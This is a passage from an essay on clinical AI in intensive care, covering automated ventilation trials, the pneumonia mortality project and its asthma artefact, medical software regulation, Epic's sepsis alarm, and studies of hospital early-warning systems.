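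The largest single trial had a different result. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial of 1,201 patients at seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The automated system was INTELLiVENT-ASV, a more fully automated successor to Hamilton's Adaptive Support Ventilation. It calculates the breath size and rate that need the least effort and corrects them according to the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out. It also uses a sensor on the patient's skin to set the oxygen concentration and PEEP, the same two settings that staff were meant to adjust under the LDS protocol. Staff choose targets to suit the illness and can override the machine.

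The main measure was ventilator-free days, the number of the first 28 days on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with patients who died counted as zero. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal by intensive care doctors, gives these and other results:

| | Closed loop | Staff following protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
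| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment, such as turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The closed-loop group did spend less time with readings in a dangerous range, but only 13% of patients had enough data to measure this.

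Poor compliance can't explain ACTiVE's result, because patients in the closed-loop group spent a median of 96% of their hours in the right mode. The trial was large enough to detect the gain of 1.5 days its designers hoped for, if the assumptions in their plan held. However, the comparison group had unusually good care. Staff limited the size of each breath, assessed at least three times a day whether patients were ready to breathe with less help, and followed a protocol for removing support. NEJM Clinician points out that most of the earlier trials were small or took place in ICUs where practice varied. Automation probably saves time where staff are slow to reduce support, but little where they are already prompt. The Bottom Line suggests that it might do more for hospitals with fewer staff, but ACTiVE did not test this.

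A trial of 573 patients at 23 centres in seven countries also found no benefit from proportional assist ventilation, in which the ventilator pushes harder when the patient breathes in harder. Patients could do without the ventilator after a median of 7.3 days with this mode and 6.8 days with ordinary pressure support.

Research has also continued on programs that advise doctors and leave the controls to them. *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin* (Patel, Mumby and colleagues, 2024) reports the DeVENT trial, which tested one such program in patients with ARDS. The program fits a mathematical model of the lungs, sometimes called a digital twin, to each patient and uses it to work out which settings would suit that patient best.

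Staff may find a model's advice harder to follow than the LDS instructions, because each recommendation can be new to the doctor. Doctors had argued over the LDS rules and agreed on them, and staff could predict the steps.

### How widely hospitals use them

Direct counts of how often staff use these systems in routine care are scarce. Sales figures would not show this, because a hospital can own ventilators with an automated mode and never switch it on. ACTiVE gives some indication, because it recorded which mode each patient was on when the trial began. About 80 of the 1,201 patients, or 7%, were already on INTELLiVENT-ASV, and nearly nine in ten were on a conventional mode in which staff set the pressure or volume.

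This is a rough guide at best. It describes only the first hour of ventilation, when staff may start with a familiar mode and change it later, and it doesn't cover SmartCare, which doctors use for weaning. The seven hospitals had also chosen to join a trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV and owned the ventilators that offer it. Use is probably lower still at less interested hospitals.

The later history of the Utah protocols also shows that staff may not use a protocol just because it is available. Intermountain Health, which pioneered computerised ventilator protocols at its LDS Hospital, came to include them in its electronic record. MedPath lists a pilot study, *Clinical Decision Support for Mechanical Ventilation of Patients With ARDS*, in which Intermountain tried to get its doctors and respiratory therapists to use these protocols to keep breaths small. Knighton, Kean and colleagues (2020) studied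 what helped and hindered staff in doing so in *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*. Intermountain then ran a two-year trial of ways to introduce such a protocol at 12 of its hospitals, so it was still working on getting staff to follow one three decades after the first LDS patients.

### Fit, benefit and the claim of absorption

Miller and Masarie's argument explains well why some systems were used more than others. Doctors seldom used the Leeds program for long, while the LDS protocols ran day and night for years and staff followed about nine in ten instructions. But the LDS protocols had other advantages besides better wiring. Staff needed a decision about the ventilator every hour or so, with or without a computer. The instructions were small and reversible, and doctors had agreed to the rules beforehand. A program for diagnosing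 abdominal pain could have received all its data automatically and still lacked these advantages.

Fit is a much weaker explanation of whether patients benefited. In East's trial, staff used the program almost continuously, but survival did not measurably improve. In ACTiVE, the machine carried out its own decisions, which almost entirely removes the problem of fit, yet patients did no better than those whose staff followed protocols. These results favour Hanson and Marshall's view that a program adds little where competent people already do the job. Lellouche's trial is the best evidence against this view, since computer-driven weaning halved the median weaning time even though most of the hospitals had their own written protocols.

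Ventilation also supports the claim that early clinical AI was absorbed into ordinary equipment better than ECG interpretation does. SmartCare descends directly from an expert system that used if-then production rules, as MYCIN did, and that Dojat's team described in a medical AI journal. A doctor who turns on SmartCare today is using the rules of experienced French intensive care doctors, probably without thinking of it as AI.

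But SmartCare is only one of the eight commercial systems that Rose and colleagues listed in 2015, and most of the others came from a different tradition. Adaptive Support Ventilation and proportional assist ventilation use formulas for the mechanics of breathing, the kind of fixed model that Dojat's group thought too rigid to replace a doctor's judgement. Their spread would be a success for control engineering, so counting every automated ventilator as a descendant of MYCIN would exaggerate what expert systems contributed.

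Shortliffe could fairly count SmartCare as a success, because he included methods that survived under other names. Coiera asked whether the research had changed the practice of medicine, and by that standard SmartCare succeeds only if hospitals use it regularly and wean patients sooner because of it. Some of the trials show that this can happen, but nobody has shown that it happens in most of the ICUs that own the machines.

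## Did it matter that doctors could not see how a prediction was reached?

A doctor using SmartCare can watch the patient breathe and judge within minutes whether lowering the ventilator pressure was right. She can't check a predicted 60% risk of death this way, so she has to trust the number or know where it came from. That is why critics expected opacity to keep neural networks out of hospitals.

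### What doctors asked for

Even before neural networks reached medicine, doctors wanted computer programs to give reasons for their advice. *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 doctors about consultation programs such as MYCIN. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were on Stanford's medical faculty or practised nearby. They rated 15 possible features of a program from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important).

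| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

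Doctors surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe ranked the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of a program, and they did not insist that it always be right. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

These answers are a poor guide to what doctors went on to do. Ease of use ranked only ninth of the 15 features, yet doctors gave up the Leeds program partly because of the time it took. The questionnaire did not make respondents choose between features, so they could ask for explanations without giving up anything else. Nearly half of them had no experience with computers. MYCIN already offered the feature they wanted most, but it never entered routine care.

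Hart and Wyatt raised this problem with neural networks in 1990, after trying to build one for patients with chest pain. They trained several networks on 174 patients and tested the best ones on 73 others. The better of the two designs was right in 70% of cases and missed 27% of the patients it should have identified, which they considered clinically unacceptable. They worried that researchers were using networks without discipline and had no good way to validate them.

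Hart and Wyatt saw opacity as a problem for developers as well as doctors. When a rule-based program such as Wyatt's ACORN gives bad advice, its developers can find the rule responsible and change it, whereas the developers of a neural network can only look at its weights. But the chest-pain network was also inaccurate, and doctors would have been right to ignore it even if its predictions had come with reasons.

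### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University decided against using an accurate neural network because nobody could see how it reached its predictions. The team wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home with antibiotics. Home treatment cost a small fraction of what a hospital stay did, and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home.

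Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, 11% of whom had died. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and used it to pick those most likely to survive among the other 4,352. They then counted how many of the patients picked had died.

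The models' error rates were all within one percentage point. Fewer than 1.5% of the patients in the 30% that each model rated safest had died. The lowest error rate always came from the neural network, the logistic regression or a method that blends several regressions. Cooper and colleagues calculated that proving a difference between the regression and another model would take about 450,000 patients on average.

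The models differed much more in size. The network used all 46 findings and had about 600 weights, while the smallest model needed nine findings and ten numbers and could fit on a sheet of paper. Cooper and colleagues listed it as a weakness that the network was a black box, because it was hard to see what it had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

Another of the eight methods generated its own rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". When the program was set to penalise a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a needless high-risk label, it classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk. Of those, 15 had died, which was about the 1% the project's doctors would accept.

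Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the program learned a surprising rule. According to the rule, a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked its doctors, who regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. They thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals would have admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

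Invented numbers show how good care can make a dangerous condition look protective:

| Patients | Number | Treated in | Died | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 10,000 | Ordinary ward | 1,100 | 11% |
| With asthma | 900 | ICU | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | 100 | Ordinary ward | 20 | 20% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | | 65 | 6.5% |

Patients with asthma died almost twice as often as other patients on the ordinary ward, but much less often overall, because nine in ten of them went to the ICU. The models received each patient's findings on admission but not the treatment that followed, so a model would learn that asthma lowers the odds of death by about 44%.

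Suppose doctors send home anyone with a predicted risk below 1%. A young patient's predicted risk would be 1.6%, but it drops to 0.9% because she has asthma, so the program recommends sending her home. She then misses the intensive care that made the predicted risk low for patients with asthma.

Testing a model on held-back patients does not reveal that it wrongly treats asthma as lowering the risk of death. Those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the patients used to train it, so the model would predict their deaths better than one that raises the risk for asthma. Testing it on patients from other hospitals would not reveal the mistake either if doctors there also sent people with asthma to the ICU.

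### Why the team turned the network down

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team went ahead only with models that people could read. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the team could correct that by changing one weight. They assumed that the network had learned the same thing and could have repaired it, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they had no way of knowing what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially intensive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

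The team inferred from the rules that the network had learned the asthma pattern, but nobody saw it in the network itself. The explanation about intensive care was the doctors' judgement, and the team had not measured it. Both the inference and the explanation are plausible. The underlying fault was in the data, and the researchers knew about it in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues, like Cooper and colleagues, wrote that their approach assumed patients who rarely died in hospital would also rarely die at home. From the readable rule, they learned of one group for whom this assumption was false.

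The team also lost little accuracy by giving up the network, although some published figures suggest otherwise. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on a second set of patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that comparison, which covered 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and certain ICU admissions as well as deaths. The regression had reached 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but fell to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers chose its variables. The readable rules reached 0.851, and the difference between them and the network could have been due to chance. So the case does not show how much accuracy doctors would give up for a model they can read.

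The 2005 paper also shows why the network remained tempting. It would have admitted 43% of the test patients, compared with the 59% their doctors admitted. Of the 394 patients it would have sent home, five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. At the paper's 1994 prices of $7,517 for a hospital case and at most $421 for home treatment, the lower admission rate would save roughly $1.5 billion a year for pneumonia patients seen in American emergency departments. But doctors had treated only 280 of the test patients at home, so at least 114 of the 394 had recovered or died in hospital. The estimate assumes they would have done as well at home, an assumption that failed for asthma. Cooper and colleagues called their analysis preliminary.

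Doctors did get a readable tool from this research. Michael Fine, the project's pneumonia specialist, and his colleagues built the Pneumonia Severity Index from the same 14,199 patients and published it in 1997. To use the index, a doctor adds up points for 20 findings. American guidelines still recommend it for deciding whom to admit. A doctor can see from the score sheet that the index gives no points for asthma, and can allow for that.

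### A readable model of the same patients

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, with the same training and test groups. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement and a few terms for pairs of measurements:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the risk of death, β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve, or a surface for a pair of variables, that the computer learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Like a neural network, this model can learn that both low and high temperatures are dangerous, but a doctor can look at its temperature curve on its own.

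The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. Caruana later wrote that the model was as accurate as the best neural networks the project had trained in the 1990s.

The asthma pattern reappeared, along with others that the project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana adds heart disease. These patients, too, had probably reached care sooner and received more of it. An expert can correct such a pattern by setting its curve to zero or redrawing it. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data, because a model trained without it could pick up part of the same pattern from related findings such as wheezing, where nobody would think to look for it.

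He also points out that the asthma curve is wrong only for someone deciding whether to withhold intensive treatment. An insurer estimating how many of its pneumonia patients will die should use the curve as it stands, because those with asthma will continue to receive that treatment.

Readable models also have limits. Almost anyone would question a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but other faults are less obvious. The age curve jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that less active treatment of the very old might explain the second, though the second might also be an artefact. Another model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could check them all, so the researchers sorted them by how much each one affected a particular patient's predicted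 risk.

### Could trials replace explanations?

Doctors use many things they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) makes the same point about magnetic resonance imaging, whose workings few clinicians really understand. On this view, a network that has improved patients' outcomes in good trials needs no explanation. The article also quotes a group of doctors and researchers who reported a common reply, that machine learning is new, so the burden of proof is on it, and that patients have little reason to trust a diagnosis their doctor can't explain.

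The comparison with drugs is only partly fair, because the pneumonia network had predicted deaths accurately in old records but had not passed the kind of test that drugs do. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed such a test, a trial that would randomise doctors to decide with or without a model's help. They ruled out randomising patients to home or hospital because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

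Such a trial might still miss the danger to patients with asthma. Suppose that following the network doubled their death rate in the invented example, from 6.5% to 13%. Researchers who knew to count these patients separately would need about 320 of them in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm, which means enrolling about 3,600 pneumonia patients per group. Without knowing to do this, they would see only the overall death rate rise from 10.6% to 11.2%, and would need about 44,000 patients per group for the same chance of detecting it. A readable model is useful even to someone who trusts only trials, because it shows which patients to count separately.

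The accuracy of a prediction also depends more on local conditions than the effect of a drug does. Aspirin has much the same effect in Pittsburgh and Mumbai, while APACHE II predicted too few deaths in one country and too many in another. The results of a neural network trial would therefore be less likely than those of a drug trial to apply to other hospitals, or to the same hospital ten years later.

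Still, hospitals had not adopted MYCIN even though it could show its rules, and SUPPORT's forecasts had little effect even though they came from a published statistical formula. The best evidence that understanding a program helps comes from LDS Hospital, where staff who knew the ventilator rules rejected most of the incorrect instructions. However, they had learned the rules through months of daily use, not from explanations on a screen.

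### Who would answer for a mistake?

Doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey also thought, on balance, that patients would blame the program for errors in treatment and that the government would gain more control over medical practice. They slightly disagreed that serious legal and ethical problems would follow. Opinions on all three varied widely. In another survey, *Why doctors don't use computers*, practising doctors were more worried than students and residents about how computers would affect their professional role. The doctors' attitudes also affected how much they used a hospital information system, though they used it to enter orders and read results, not to get advice.

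A malpractice court generally asks whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. A doctor who sent a patient with asthma home because of an unexplained prediction would struggle to show that she had checked it. If the prediction came from a written rule, she could at least explain why she had agreed with it. But once most doctors used prediction programs, a doctor who ignored a program's warning might have to justify that under the same standard.

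The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a policy on medical software in 1987 and revised it in 1989. According to the Federal Register (1996), the 1989 draft would have exempted software from active oversight if it allowed for "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", meaning that clinicians could use their own judgement to check and interpret the output. The exemption did not cover software that belonged to a device the agency had already classified. MYCIN would probably have qualified because it gave advice that a doctor could accept or reject, but a program that ran a ventilator would not have.

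According to the law firm Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), the FDA eventually abandoned its attempt at a general policy because the amount of medical software was growing so quickly. This left developers without a final rule, and the uncertainty may have discouraged some companies. Hanson and Marshall listed complex regulation among the obstacles to expert systems.

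But regulation explains this history poorly. The consultation programs that the FDA meant to leave unregulated mostly failed, while hospitals bought ECG machines and ventilators with automated modes, which regulators did examine. Established manufacturers had the staff and money to get a device approved, and university research groups usually did not. Mintz also reports that an FDA study of recalls from 1983 to 1991 attributed more than 90% of software-related device failures to design errors, generally because manufacturers had not validated the software before production. This finding supports testing software properly, whether or not anyone can understand how it reaches its results.

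In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and professionals must be able to review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on it. A set of rules can meet the review condition more easily than a neural network can. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed how it applies the exemption, for example to software that offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, but the statute still requires that professionals be able to review the basis of the recommendations.

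The FDA still oversees some software that does work much like MYCIN's. RAPS (2017), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, quotes Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, on programs that analyse a spinal fluid test to diagnose tuberculous or viral meningitis. He said the agency would continue to oversee them because an inaccurate result could seriously harm the patient. The ten cases in MYCIN's blinded test included both types of meningitis.

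European law has no such exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 also requires high-risk systems, including AI in devices that need such an assessment, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and to allow human oversight. These AI Act requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

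A 2024 EU directive also makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It counts software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. When a case is too technically complex for an injured patient to prove a defect, a court can presume one if the patient shows that it is likely. Opacity could therefore become a legal risk for the company that sells the software as well as for the doctor who relies on it.

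### How to tell whether opacity kept systems out

Researchers would have to compare tools that differ in little except whether doctors can see the reasons for a prediction. They could use a model like the one Caruana and colleagues built in 2015. Half of the doctors would see only the predicted risk, and the other half would also see the curves that contributed most to it. The model's accuracy and the effort of using the program would be the same for both groups.

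A test of whether reasons help should include some predictions that are wrong in the way the asthma rule was. If reasons help, doctors who see them will reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones. Suppose doctors reject half of the wrong predictions when they see only a number and 65% when they also see reasons. Detecting that difference would take about 170 wrong predictions per group, and more if each doctor judged several. Reasons could also make doctors reject fewer wrong predictions, because a plausible reason may persuade a doctor to accept one.

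Such an experiment would show how doctors behave now, but not why hospitals turned systems down in the 1990s. To learn that, historians would need records from the time, such as the minutes of hospital committees that considered buying a program. Even the pneumonia decision is known mainly from accounts Caruana published about two decades later, although the 1997 paper had already listed the network's opacity as a weakness. The developers stopped that network before any practising doctor had the chance to refuse it, so a search limited to doctors' complaints would miss such cases.

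## Does the history fit the clinical AI of 2025 and 2026?

Several obstacles that early developers complained about have shrunk. Hospitals in rich countries keep electronic records, software can read blood results and vital signs without manual entry, and researchers can train models on data from hundreds of thousands of patients. If these obstacles were the main reason hospitals did not use the early systems, hospitals should now be using many of the newer systems, and patients should be doing better.

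### Many models, few at the bedside

A group in Rotterdam has twice reviewed how far ICU models have progressed toward routine care. It graded each published study on a nine-level scale adapted from NASA, which runs from an idea on paper to evaluation in routine care. It included only models that learn from data, which excludes programs that follow written rules. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) covered work up to July 2020, and *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) covered the next four years.

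| Furthest stage reached | Up to July 2020 | July 2020 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Development (levels 1 to 4) | 441 (89%) | 936 (74%) |
| Test on outside data (level 5) | 35 (7%) | 302 (24%) |
| Running live on a ward, without a test of its effect (levels 6 and 7) | 8 (2%) | 10 (1%) |
| Test of its effect on care (level 8) | 10 (2%) | 15 (1%) |
| Evaluation in routine care (level 9) | 0 | 0 |
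| **All studies** | **494** | **1,263** |

Researchers now test their models on outside data much more often, as Wyatt and Altman asked in 1995, but few go further. The number of studies more than doubled, but the number that reached a ward rose only from 18 to 25.

Predicting death was the main task of the neural networks of the 1990s and is still the most popular aim. Berkhout and colleagues found 403 studies of it, and none had moved beyond testing on outside data to use in practice. Of the 25 models that reached a ward, 13 analysed images or video, where doctors can check the result themselves, as they can with the ECG machine.

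Van de Sande and colleagues suggested that developing a model on old records is relatively easy, while producing information that doctors need for a decision is much harder. Nearly half of the newer development studies used MIMIC, a free collection of records from one American hospital, which researchers can use to build and publish a model without consulting clinical staff. Berkhout and colleagues added that most funding goes to new models, not to putting existing ones into use.

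These counts understate what hospitals do, because they cover only published studies and a hospital can run a commercial product for years without publishing anything. Berkhout and colleagues also excluded models meant for use outside the ICU, which leaves out the alarms that now monitor patients across whole hospitals. But a review from July 2026, *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*, still describes AI's move into routine ICU practice as limited.

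### Does the software know more than the staff?

Hanson and Marshall thought expert systems had little to offer a hospital full of experts. The best modern test of that idea is a sepsis alarm released in 2018 by Epic Systems, an American company that supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the program uses data already in the record to give each patient a score from 0 to 100. It was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as APACHE II.

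Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores from 38,455 stays at their own hospital, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | **2,552** | **35,903** | **38,455** |

The alarm flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of all the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. Doctors gave antibiotics in time to most of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged. The other 183 did not get them in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one who might have received antibiotics sooner because of the alarm.

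Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a different question. Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

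Including antibiotic orders in the model's inputs made this worse. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and an antibiotic, the score rises, and she gets a warning about a patient she is already treating. In old records, the high score looks like an excellent prediction. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which Jenna Wiens and her colleagues suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. They judged that such models did not yet seem to get more out of the data than clinicians did.

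Accuracy also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, reports that outside tests of this first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The Leeds program had lost accuracy in much the same way when it moved to Scotland.

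Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed many of these faults. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set each site's threshold so that the alarm would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

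| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

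The new version beat the old one at every site, probably in part because it was trained locally, as the Mumbai network had been. Most of its alerts are still false, because sepsis is uncommon. Of 1,000 visits in Michigan, 41 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches 25 of them. It also flags 163 (17%) of the 959 visits without sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also tested how well the program predicted sepsis before staff had ordered an antibiotic, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor circulation. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the program caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. The first version never had evidence this good that a program can detect sepsis before staff do, though a nurse may worry about a patient for hours before anyone orders a test.

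The figures overstate the program's performance because they exclude some early cases. The program needs a blood count to score new patients reliably, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

Simple scores also remain hard to beat. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study of 362,926 hospital visits, compared six scores for spotting patients who were about to deteriorate. A machine-learning score called eCART did best, but NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand from vital signs, did better than two other AI scores, including Epic's Deterioration Index. At the highest alert level, the median warning time was one hour for Epic's index, eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART. Hanson and Marshall's objection therefore still applies to some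 AI products but not to others.

### Laboratory triumphs then and now

The latest diagnostic systems make a stronger case against the view that software adds little to expertise. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO against generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to give a diagnosis. Microsoft AI (October 2026) gives the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. They look much more impressive beside the famous results of the 1970s:

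| Test | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds program, abdominal pain, 1971 | 91.8% correct | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| MYCIN, meningitis, 1979 | 65% of ratings acceptable | 55.5% (average of five specialists) |
| MAI-DxO, very hard published cases, 2026 | 83% correct | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, more typical emergency cases, 2026 | 80% correct | 47% |

Microsoft's system had to choose what to ask, whereas the Stanford team gave MYCIN a finished summary of each case. Microsoft's system also covered a far wider range of illness than either older program, and its lead was much larger. The doctors working on the very hard cases could use reference materials, so the system did more than recall facts they could have looked up.

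The MYCIN and Microsoft studies are not fully comparable, because Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN against infection specialists and Microsoft tested its system against generalists. Generalists are a reasonable comparison because they are the doctors most patients see first, but a hospital can send a very hard case to a specialist.

Simulated patients also leave out the part of the work where the Leeds program failed. They give a clear answer to every question and no other patients are waiting, whereas doctors on a ward may disagree about the findings themselves, as Berg saw. MAI-DxO may cope with this better than a program with fixed symptom frequencies, because it can ask again or order another test, but only a trial with real patients can show whether it does.

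### Do the patients do better?

Wyatt and Altman complained that developers rarely tested whether their models improved care. Some developers now do, but most of their study designs cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

The best-known example is TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a study of more than 590,000 patient visits at several hospitals. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not.

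The researchers did not decide at random which alerts clinicians would act on. Clinicians decided, and they may have responded faster to patients who were easier to help. In an invented example, 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 21% of those with a confusing picture die, whatever the staff do about the alert:

| | Obvious sepsis | Confusing picture | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acted within three hours | 70% of patients | 30% of patients | 13.3% |
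| Clinician did not | 40% of patients | 60% of patients | 16.6% |

The gap is 3.3 points, even though the alert has saved nobody. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences such as age and blood pressure, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression or how busy the ward was that night. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if clinicians hurried to the sickest patients first. Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the value of responding to alerts, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know what happens with and without it.

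In 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of 11 New Jersey hospitals before and after they began using Epic's Deterioration Index to automatically message the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, without a significant rise in transfers to the ICU.

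Those raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduces this to 18%, equivalent to a drop in the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%. So part of the raw improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods, and some unmeasured differences probably remain. Trained staff may also have recorded vital signs more often, which could push some less sick patients over the high-risk threshold and lower the average death rate in that group. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) sensibly reports an association.

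The hospitals had also trained staff and changed who responded to a deteriorating patient. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the benefit. That is plausible, since the same Deterioration Index had done worse than NEWS at spotting these patients.

Another study of the index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), gave stronger evidence of cause and effect. It covered 9,938 patients on four general medical units at one academic hospital and used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores fall just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Patients just above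 it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response call, a transfer to the ICU or resuscitation.

This 2024 study counted fewer rapid response calls as a benefit, whereas the New Jersey system was supposed to work by prompting more of them. Deaths are a better measure than calls, because staff decide whether to make a call and a change in the number of calls does not by itself show whether patients are healthier.

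The strongest evidence comes from a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with an early warning system and 0.95% in the others. Patients in the warning units also went home sooner. The difference in death rates amounts to about one fewer death for every 250 admissions. This is a very large effect for a warning system, and other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

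The system in this trial was designed to learn from what nurses wrote in the record. Epic's first model had picked up clinicians' suspicions by accident, which made it look better than it was. A nurse may be uneasy about a patient hours before a doctor comes round, so a program that passes this on can help even if it adds nothing to what the staff as a whole know. Hanson and Marshall, by contrast, had assumed that expertise in the building would reach the patient.

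### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

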